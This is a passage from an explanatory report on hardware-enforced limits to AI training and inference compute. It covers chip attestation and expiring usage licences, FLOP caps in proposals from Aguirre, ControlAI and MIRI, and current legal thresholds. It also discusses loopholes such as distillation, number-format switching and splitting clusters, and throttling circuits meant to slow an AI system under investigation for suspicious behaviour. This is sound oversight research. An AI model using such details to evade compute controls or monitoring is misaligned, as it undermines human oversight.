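# Hardware-enforced limits on AI training and inference compute, and whether a concentrated chip supply chain makes them enforceable

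## What is a hardware-enforced compute cap, and why was it proposed?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation, or "compute", that anyone may use to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Under a hardware-enforced cap, the chips themselves help enforce the limit. They send a regulator trustworthy reports of their work, or they slow down and stop once they have done the amount of work the regulator has licensed.

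The most ambitious proposals come from people who fear AI systems that outperform humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that human institutions could almost certainly not control such systems, and that the only known way to build them requires enormous computations, so preventing those computations would prevent the systems from being built. A more modest motive came from American export policy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted something more precise than a blanket ban. Their *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes chips that would enforce conditions on their own use after export.

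### Accelerators, training and inference

The AI systems in question are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting the weights repeatedly until the outputs are useful. This takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic, which developers run on AI accelerators, chips built for the purpose, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs. A large training run spreads one network across thousands of accelerators, which must exchange results constantly. Fast links between chips are a major difference between these accelerators and the graphics cards in gaming computers.

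A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and the total work in a computing job is measured in FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the speed of an H100 chip as about 10^15 FLOP/s and the work needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. At that speed, one H100 would need roughly ten years to do the same total work that 3,640 of them could do in a day.

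Running a trained model is called inference. A single copy needs far less hardware than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). But a popular model answers millions of people, so inference can use a lot of computing power in total. The paper cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload.

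Aguirre proposed limiting both training and inference. His proposal would cap total FLOP to limit how much computation goes into a network, which he takes as a rough proxy for how capable it becomes, and cap FLOP/s to limit how fast the finished system runs. Using leaked figures for GPT-4, he estimated that 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s was enough for such a model to process text at about human speed. A speed limit above that level would stop a system from thinking vastly faster than the people supervising it.

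### Caps and thresholds

Governments already write amounts of computation into law, but mostly as thresholds that trigger duties and leave the activity legal. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, and the developer must assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. An American executive order of October 2023 also used compute thresholds to impose reporting duties, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. A cap would forbid any run above the limit. Aguirre's first version would combine a cap with a threshold, requiring developers to register any training run larger than a hundredth of the cap.

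Both the European and the American rules relied on figures that companies reported about themselves. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither government set up an independent technical way to check them. Relying on unchecked figures may be tolerable when a false one saves a company some paperwork, but much less so when it lets a company build something its competitors are not allowed to build. This is the main reason advocates of caps want evidence from the chips.

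### How a secret key ties hardware to software

A compute cap needs to work on the same principle as existing phones that lock when stolen, so that someone can have the hardware and still be unable to use it.

The protection starts with a key, which in cryptography is a very long number. Every iPhone contains a security processor called the Secure Enclave, which holds a root key that Apple describes as unique to the device. The processor can calculate with the key, but software cannot read it and the phone's owner cannot copy it to another phone.

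A digital signature relies on two matching keys. The holder of the private key keeps it secret and uses it to sign a file, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature. If someone alters even one character of the file, the check fails. Apple signs the software for its phones with its private key. When a phone starts, code permanently built into the chip checks the signature on the first piece of software before running it, that piece checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. Apple calls this a chain of trust. If a check fails, the phone goes into a recovery mode instead of starting normally.

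A thief can erase a stolen iPhone but cannot install a version of its operating system that skips the theft check, because only Apple can sign one. The erased phone has to contact Apple's servers before it will work again, and the servers won't activate it if its owner has reported it stolen.

Attestation uses the same tools to prove something to a distant party. Suppose a regulator wants to know which firmware, the low-level software that operates a chip, a particular chip is running. The regulator's server sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, which would differ if the firmware had been changed at all, and uses its private key to sign the fingerprint and the random number together. The server checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer recorded for that chip. Because the random number is new each time, the owner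 cannot record a genuine response and replay it later.

Applying this to AI accelerators requires few new ideas. The manufacturer signs only firmware that counts operations as required. That firmware also requires a usage licence, a signed permission that expires. Without a current licence, the chip slows down or stops. The chip must also reject older firmware, or the owner could reinstall a version from before the rule. Shavit notes that Nvidia used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, and CNAS found many of the necessary features in chips already on sale from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia.

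A compute cap is harder to enforce than a phone lock. A phone's owner wants the lock to work because it protects against thieves, but a compute cap restricts the chips' owner, who may have thousands of chips, a laboratory and years to work on defeating it. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of these features do not usually withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

### Why regulate chips

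Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of an AI system, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Large clusters are detectable. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s in 2023 that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, by their calculation, and it needs a large building with a substantial power connection. Hardware is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one person's job cannot do another's at the same time. Finally, chips can be counted and their speeds are published, so an inspector who knows how many an organisation has can work out the largest training run it could complete in a year.

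Software has none of these properties to the same degree. Once a researcher publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues recall that the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A trained model is also a file, and somebody who steals or downloads the weights can run them on so little hardware that regulators are unlikely to notice. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues do not expect rules on the use of AI to be enough for the gravest risks. A training cap must meet a demanding standard because a single violation produces a file that can spread without anyone breaking the training limit again.

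The supply chain strengthens the case for a cap because a few companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips. A rule imposed on those companies would cover the chips before they are shipped around the world. Aguirre concluded that checking compliance would need the cooperation of only "a handful of large companies".

Satellite images may reveal a data centre but not what its chips are doing, and the accelerators that train a language model can also simulate the climate. Shavit compares the problem to the one nuclear inspectors face, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. The features inside the chip are meant to record activity that no outside observer can see.

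### From monitoring to caps

Shavit's March 2023 paper proposed a way to catch violators afterwards, rather than a lock to stop them. At random moments, a chip's firmware would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The chip's owner would keep a full record of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and test whether the recorded training runs could have produced the fingerprints. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could hold a secret stock.

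Random sampling works well against large runs because they use so many chips. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3 would take about 24,300. For a worldwide stock of ten million chips, he estimated that policing runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. He listed as a limitation of the scheme that hundreds of thousands of accelerators were already in circulation, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable even to locate them.

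Aguirre's essay, published that November, went beyond gathering evidence and proposed requiring permission for computation. Large, fast clusters would need regular approval from a remote "custodian", either the chip manufacturer or a body that included it. The custodian would receive readings from the hardware and authorise each further block of computation. The United States would build the system first. A treaty with China and the other chip-making countries would then give a new United Nations agency the same power of approval, and the agency could enforce a cap by withholding approval. The 2023 version gave no figures for the limits, but Aguirre proposed specific ones in 2025.

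Think-tank reports in 2024 made the idea more concrete. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip and estimated that leading firms could develop it in 18 months to four years. A RAND report noted that the H100 already has internal counters for its operations, but Ansari considers them weak protection against a determined owner because Nvidia built them for debugging. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the Commerce Department had asked in October 2023 for hardware designs that could limit the training of large, potentially dangerous models, and suggested that such chips might be exempt from export restrictions.

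The February 2024 survey by Sastry and colleagues had 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. It covered hardware limits alongside milder options such as a chip registry, and the authors said they disagreed about which, if any, would be desirable.

More designs have been proposed since. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of licence-checking blocks across each chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a separate guarantee processor that monitors the accelerator. Neither approach was ready for use when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026. He classed on-chip metering of computation as still needing research and development, his category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

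### What enforcement requires

A good lock on a chip is only part of an enforceable cap. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, offer a useful way to test the whole scheme. They start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break the rule must be under supervision, and derive three requirements:

- Chips under supervision must obey the limit.
- New chips must come under supervision as they leave the factory.
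- Regulators must find the chips that already exist and bring them under supervision as well.

A serious failure to meet any one of these requirements can defeat the cap. For example, perfect locks on next year's chips would not restrain someone with a warehouse full of this year's chips. The requirements also depend on one another. If every new chip enters the system, the search for hidden chips is one large task at the start rather than a permanent one.

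Their test covers only whether the rule holds. The rule is worth having only if limiting computation still limits what AI can do. Aguirre himself questioned whether it would, citing a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, it would fall almost a hundredfold in five years. He wrote that a fixed limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. Regulators could lower the cap to keep pace, but they would then have to find and supervise much smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit comes down.

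## What exactly would be capped, and at what level?

A compute cap needs a numerical limit and a rule for deciding which computations count towards it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that only four gave figures. The highest training limit among the four is a thousand times the lowest.

### Four proposals

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would start with a limit of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP/s on running a system. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, has the same training limit but a lower speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" and mentions a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. The strictest plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research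 Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

| Proposal | Training limit | Speed or hardware limit | Supervision below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
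| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | Reporting above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | Licences above 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models | No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP |

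The 10^25 entry is less firm than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the figure as one that regulatory proposals often cite, and those proposals call for closer scrutiny of developers who cross it, not a ban. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote that paper, and Barten later listed 10^25 as the paper's outright limit.

The 16-chip rule limits the amount of hardware in a cluster, not the amount of computation it performs. Under the draft treaty, accelerators belong to one cluster if they sit in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together. A cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s may operate only at a site that the treaty's inspectors monitor. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in one building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in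 2025, so few individuals would own that many.

### Why the levels differ so much

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares possible compute thresholds with the frontier, meaning the largest training runs of the day. A threshold above the frontier (10^26 FLOP by the paper's March 2025 figures) applies only to systems nobody has built yet, whose abilities are hard to predict. A threshold at the frontier (10^25 FLOP) may come too late, because models of that size may already have dangerous abilities. A threshold below the frontier (10^24 FLOP) is the most cautious, but it may burden developers for no benefit.

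Aguirre set his training limit at 10^27 FLOP, which was more than anyone had used to train a system by then. In *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *How to not build AGI*, he says a different number might be justified once researchers understand better how ability grows with computation. The limit could be this high because he meant it only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to stop human-level systems from causing serious disruption unless it is "quite low". For those systems he relies on safety regulation and on strict liability, under which developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless. A developer could avoid strict liability by staying at or below a tenth of each cap.

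*A Narrow Path*, which aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, also relies heavily on rules that apply below the cap. Under the licences described in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a developer who wants to train above 10^25 FLOP must first submit plans for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures. Data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 100 H100s, must track their hardware and check who their customers are. Some activities would be illegal at any size, such as using AI systems to improve other AI systems. The 10^19 speed limit also protects the training limit if it applies to whole data centres, as the licence does, because a data centre running continuously at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

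Al Ramiah and colleagues favor a compute figure because regulators can measure it before training begins and lawmakers already use such figures. They considered adding the speed of a chip's memory and of the links between chips, which both affect how much training a cluster can actually do. They decided that these measures were too complicated and variable to serve as the main trigger. Under their proposal, an expert panel would revise the limit regularly, and would have grounds to do so whenever a new model matched earlier results on a broad set of tests with less computation.

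MIRI proposed the cap furthest below the frontier and explained why in an essay. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could take over AI research. Researchers can predict how a model's error in guessing text will fall as they add computation, but those predictions don't show when a particular dangerous ability will appear. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

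The essay adds a practical reason, that part of the safety margin would be gone before any treaty took effect. MIRI expected a treaty to be one or two years away, and the computation needed for a given level of ability was falling about threefold a year. After two years of such progress, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one trained with about 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing. MIRI calls its figure a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence.

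Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so Scher and colleagues do not try to stop people from using them. They would cap further training of these models at 10^23 FLOP, which would rule out large modifications. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as precedent for setting a limit below what parties already have.

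A comment on MIRI's essay raises the possibility that 10^20 FLOP would be enough to build a superintelligence. One H100 at full speed could perform that many operations in about 28 hours, and no inspectorate could police that. The most cautious limit may therefore be unenforceable. MIRI acknowledges that higher limits are easier to monitor but gave little weight to this in choosing its own.

### How the largest runs of 2026 compare

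Leading developers seldom publish how much computation they use, so any comparison with the runs of 2026 is an estimate. The research group Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of Aguirre's limit. An analysis by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, cited by Scher and colleagues, found that the computation behind frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. One more year at that rate gives 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so the largest runs of 2026 have probably passed 10^27 FLOP, although a developer that put more of its computing power into inference could have stayed below it.

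In March 2025, Aguirre's proposed cap would have left every existing model legal and stopped the next generation. If the estimate is right, adopting the same cap now would require leading companies to keep new training runs smaller than the largest they have already done. MIRI's limit would require a far larger cut, to about a two-thousandth of the estimated size of the biggest runs.

### Aguirre's path from a pause to an agency

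*Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* turn the plan from Aguirre's 2023 essay into four stages.

1. The American government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request goes to companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. The government urges other countries to follow and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
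2. Within about a year, developers in the United States must register every run above 10^25 FLOP. Chip manufacturers must meet new requirements as well. The custodian's approval becomes compulsory for clusters with fast links and a speed of at least 10^18 FLOP/s, and the custodian reports their total computation to a federal agency.
3. A treaty with China and the other chip-making countries creates the international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Custodians send their figures to this agency as well as to their own governments. Members restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that stay outside.
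4. The chips report their use directly to the international agency. Limits agreed through the agency become law in the member countries. The agency can lower them to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if developers can show that larger systems are safe.

The first stage needs no new technology, since it is a request backed by the government's influence over the companies. Aguirre thinks updates to existing chips could meet many of the second stage's requirements, but expects a robust system to need new generations of hardware. The third and fourth stages depend on whether other governments would join.

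### From FLOP to chips and days

To see what a limit means in practice, divide it by the speed of the hardware. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Assuming that it does useful work 40 per cent of the time, the calculation is:

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

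For 100,000 H100s and a total of 10^27 FLOP, this gives 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

| Hardware | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

The bottom row shows how much time a regulator would have to react. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, an inspector who visited a cluster of 100,000 H100s every month would have many chances to notice a forbidden run before it finished. With a limit of 10^24, the same cluster could exceed the limit within several hours. A low limit on large clusters therefore requires either permission in advance or chips that stop by themselves. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that requires permission. It would station American and Chinese inspectors at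 the training site, and both would have to approve in writing any run above 10^22 FLOP before it started. The inspectors would also check that the training program used only methods from an approved list.

The top row shows the reason for the 16-chip rule. A group that stayed within the rule could pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks but would need about five years to reach the ban threshold. The treaty tolerates such groups passing the monitoring threshold and relies on five years being too long to make reaching the ban threshold worthwhile. MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't find every cluster this small, but hopes somebody would notice one that had been working on a single model for years.

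A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow 100,000 H100s if each chip were counted at its full rated speed, and a limit of 10^19 would allow 10,000. If the law counted only the operations the chips actually performed, and they ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the same limits would allow 250,000 and 25,000. A law that gave only a figure in FLOP/s would leave companies and regulators to argue over a 2.5-fold difference in the number of chips allowed.

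### Precision

The conversions also depend on the precision of the chip's arithmetic. A chip that uses fewer bits to store each number does more operations per second, but its results are less exact. The H100's rating of about 10^15 operations per second is for 16-bit numbers, and it is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The table above gives 18 days and five years for the same chips. Their estimates are shorter because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and 50 per cent utilisation instead of 40.

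A regulator then has to decide whether an 8-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one. American export rules rate chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores almost exactly the same in either format because it does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. This measure works well for comparing chips, but it would create a loophole in a training cap. Under a limit equal to 10^24 16-bit operations, a developer could perform 2 × 10^24 8-bit operations or 4 × 10^24 4-bit operations. If the resulting model were nearly as good as one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, switching formats would have effectively doubled or quadrupled the limit.

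Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting operations two ways, as a plain total and as 16-bit equivalents, and using the higher result. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, a run of 10^24 8-bit operations would count as 10^24 rather than half that, and a run of 10^24 32-bit operations would count as 2 × 10^24.

Aguirre leaves the choice of number format to a standards body, but that choice affects how many chips a limit would allow. He estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s is the speed of about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 is close to ten times as fast as an H100 if the B200 uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 uses 16-bit numbers, but only a little over twice as fast if both use 16-bit numbers. Counted in 16-bit operations, the same limit would allow roughly 440 B200s.

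### What counts towards the total

A developer can build one model out of others, so a cap also needs rules about which earlier computations to count. *Keep the Future Human* has the most detailed rules. For a single output, such as an answer to a question, they count every earlier computation where a different result could have changed that output. Aguirre calls this set of computations the compute causal graph. Doubtful cases count unless there is a clear reason to think they had no influence.

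The graph includes producing the answer, training the model and preparing its data. If another AI system wrote some of that data, the graph also includes the training of that system and of any system that contributed to it. The chain stops where a person made a significant change to the material.

For a model trained once on text that people wrote, the total is the figure developers normally report. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, and Aguirre's rules add the compute this takes to the model's total. If the original training took 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and preparing the data and fine-tuning the model took another 10^26, the new total would be 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

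Now suppose the developer uses this model to write training material for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Training the smaller model takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP, well within the limit. But the larger model's total also counts, which brings the sum to at least 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and makes the smaller model illegal. Without this rule, developers could easily use distillation to get around a cap. The MIRI treaty defines a training run as only the work that adjusts a model's own weights, so on a literal reading the larger model's computation would not count there.

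Under Aguirre's proposal, if a developer trains several versions of a model and a person decides which to keep, the discarded versions do not count toward the total. If the developer ran ten trials of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each, only the chosen one would count. If a program made the choice, the exemption as Aguirre words it would not apply, and the other nine would add 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A company could try to keep the exemption by having an employee approve whatever the program recommended. The MIRI treaty is stricter on this point because its definition of training includes large automated searches for the best settings.

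The exception for human changes matters more as AI does more of the work of building AI. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. If a model wrote part of the program that trained its successor, and no engineer changed it much, the old model's entire training total would count towards the new one, because the new model's output depends on that code. The same could happen if the training data included web pages written by chatbots. Totals would then grow with every generation, and a fixed cap would become tighter even if each new run stayed the same size. How quickly this happened would depend on what counts as a "significant" human change, which Aguirre does not define.

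Hardware alone cannot prove how much computation counts under these rules. A chip can count the operations it performs, but it cannot detect that the text it is processing came from another model in another country three years earlier. Somebody has to keep records of where models and data came from, and somebody has to check them. Aguirre would phase in the requirement, with companies first making good-faith estimates every quarter and eventually attaching a cryptographically signed total to every output. He acknowledges that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, are less precise and include less of the computation.

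### Is a chatbot one system or a billion?

The speed limit depends on what counts as one AI system. Aguirre defines the inference rate as the computation used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time since the previous output. This definition can be tested on a chatbot with a billion users and on a team of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) working on one project.

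One user's question to the chatbot usually does not change the answer another user receives, so their conversations have separate causal graphs, apart from the training they share. Aguirre earlier estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs at least 10^15 FLOP/s to work at about human speed. At that rate, each conversation would run at a hundred-thousandth of his limit, and the service would be legal however many people used it.

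But *Keep the Future Human* also offers a shortcut, which treats the speed of the whole cluster as the inference rate of a model running steadily. Suppose one in a thousand of the billion users is receiving an answer at any moment. The service would then be handling a million conversations at once, using a total of 10^21 FLOP/s. If one cluster served them all, it would be running at ten times the limit by the shortcut, even though the same service is within the limit by the definition.

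The agents are a different case because they read one another's work. If each agent's results can change what the others do, their computations all belong to the same graph, and the team counts as one system. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 100,000 agents would reach Aguirre's limit and 10,000 would reach the one in *A Narrow Path*. Both limits would therefore allow a very large organisation of AI workers, each thinking at about human speed.

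A company might split a large team of agents into groups and have a manager rewrite the messages that pass between them. If the changes were significant, the groups would count separately. The opposite problem arises when agents from different companies negotiate or trade. Because their results also affect one another, a literal reading of the rule would combine systems that have no common owner.

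Aguirre's definition sensibly counts unrelated conversations separately and a team of cooperating agents together, but this distinction is hard to enforce. A million unrelated conversations and a million cooperating agents can put a similar load on the chips. The agents differ in that they use one another's outputs as inputs, which an operation counter does not record. A limit on the whole cluster would be much easier to enforce, but it would also restrict ordinary services with many users. Companies could respond by dividing those users among smaller, unconnected clusters.

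Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that puts no limit on inference. It would let people keep using existing models and is meant to prevent more dangerous ones from being trained. They accept that this works only if the treaty takes effect before a model exists that can do catastrophic harm when someone runs it. After that, governments would have to control inference too, and Scher and colleagues expect those controls to be more invasive.

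### What the law says now

The main compute rules in Europe and the United States are still thresholds, not caps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, presents training-compute thresholds as a way to find the models that warrant a regulator's attention. A badly chosen threshold is a smaller problem than a badly chosen cap, because a threshold that is too low only adds paperwork for some harmless models, while a cap that is too low prohibits anyone from building them.

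According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), about 20 models appeared to exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in February 2025. All of them would have exceeded a cap set at that level, as the Pause Button's is in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. Under the AI Act's timetable, the duties for developers began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

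The paper on loopholes identifies four techniques that might let a capable model escape a threshold: extensive fine-tuning, reusing an earlier model through methods such as distillation, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of computation for inference. Aguirre's accounting covers the first three by counting the earlier model's computation toward the new model's total, and his separate speed limit addresses part of the fourth. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, by contrast, a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

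US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters with fast links and a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second, the same number Aguirre later chose as a cap on inference. President Trump revoked the order, and no federal law has since replaced its thresholds.

The main American rule of this kind is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The law counts both integer and floating-point operations, so developers cannot avoid the threshold by switching number types. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has a similar purpose and takes effect in January 2027.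 In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law.

The closest the United States came to a hard limit was a chip export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It divided the world into three tiers of access to AI chips (SemiAnalysis, *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, 2025). Close allies could buy freely, and countries under arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost nothing. Most other countries each had an allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Companies could get more through special authorisations.

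The allowance limited how many chips a country could import, but not how long their owners could run them. At 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 H100s would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 19 months. The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

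## How could a chip count its work and stop at a limit?

A usage licence is a small signed file that permits one chip to do a set amount of computing, after which the chip stops or slows down. Unlike an import allowance, it would limit how much work a chip does after its sale.

### One licence from start to finish

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* sets out the full cycle. In that design many small circuits on a chip each run the cycle separately, but it is easier to follow with one:

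1. The chip starts up with an allowance of zero, so it cannot do useful work yet.
2. A circuit on the chip generates a random number 128 bits long.
3. The chip's owner sends the number to the authority that issues licences.
4. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that number, and sends the licence back.
5. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built permanently into its circuits. It also checks that the licence matches the number it generated. If both checks succeed, it adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
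6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the chip halts until it receives another licence.

The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. An owner could save last week's licence and load it again, but the chip will have generated a new number by then, so the old licence won't match. Numbers are extremely unlikely to repeat. Suppose a million chips each had a thousand of these circuits, and each circuit needed two licences a day. The authority would issue about 3.7 trillion licences in five years, and the chance that a new number matched any of the old ones would be about 1 in 10^26.

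The owner carries the messages in both directions but gains nothing by altering them, because only the authority has the private key. The chip therefore doesn't need an internet connection. Someone could take the numbers to another building on a memory stick and bring the licences back.

The scheme uses licences that expire because an owner could easily block an "off" command by disconnecting the chip from the network. But this makes honest owners depend on a steady supply of new licences. If the authority's servers failed for longer than a licence lasts, every chip would stop, so the paper recommends licences that last for days.

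### What the allowance counts

The simplest thing for a chip to count is its clock cycles, the regular ticks that keep its circuits in step. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, chose them because every AI chip can already count them and they correspond closely to hours of use. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, an H100 would use that up in just under a week.

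Cycles pass whether or not the chip does useful arithmetic, so counting them gives only an upper limit on FLOP. At the H100's rated speed for 16-bit numbers, the example licence could cover at most about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. In the earlier example of a 290-day run on 100,000 H100s, each chip would need more than 40 of these licences, giving the authority a chance each week to refuse the next one.

Existing chips can also provide a closer estimate of the arithmetic they do. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a method that needs only the clock speed and one of Nvidia's built-in counters, which records how busy the chip's matrix-arithmetic units are. Together they show what share of its peak arithmetic speed a chip is reaching. The share doesn't indicate which number format a job used, and a regulator would still need to know that to convert the share into FLOP. The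 method was made for companies looking for inefficient jobs on their own machines, and those companies have no reason to falsify the readings.

### Stopping or slowing down

When its licence expires, a chip could slow down instead of stopping completely. According to Ansari, RAND described a scheme in 2024 under which the chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for circuits that could slow a chip down cheaply. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running the calculations used in language-model inference. Most of the useful controls were in the L2 cache, a store of fast memory that the whole chip shares. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed reading a user's prompt by up to 80 per cent but barely affected writing the answer. Making the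 cache take eight times as long to respond slowed writing by 80 per cent and left reading almost unchanged. A chip would therefore need both controls to slow the whole job.

The added circuits are tiny, with fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 cycles, a small fraction of a millisecond. But nobody has built the circuits into silicon yet, and the tests covered inference but not training. Ma and colleagues intended the circuits for a different purpose, which was to slow down an AI system while people investigated its suspicious behavior.

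Whether a slowdown can enforce a compute cap depends on its size. At 1 per cent of normal speed, the 290-day run would last 79 years. At 20 per cent, the lowest speed that any one of the paper's four recommended controls produced, it would last four years, and a developer with five times as many chips could still finish it in 290 days. An 80 per cent cut is useful for delaying a developer, but it would not enforce a cap against one with a large stock of chips.

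### Three designs compared

The counter and the licence check could go in the chip's firmware, in thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, or in a separate processor.

| Design | What it adds | Could it cover chips already sold? | Time estimate from its proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | New firmware | Yes, if owners install an update | Up to a year in the best case |
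| Security blocks | About 10,000 small circuits per chip | No | Two to four years for hardware licensing in general |
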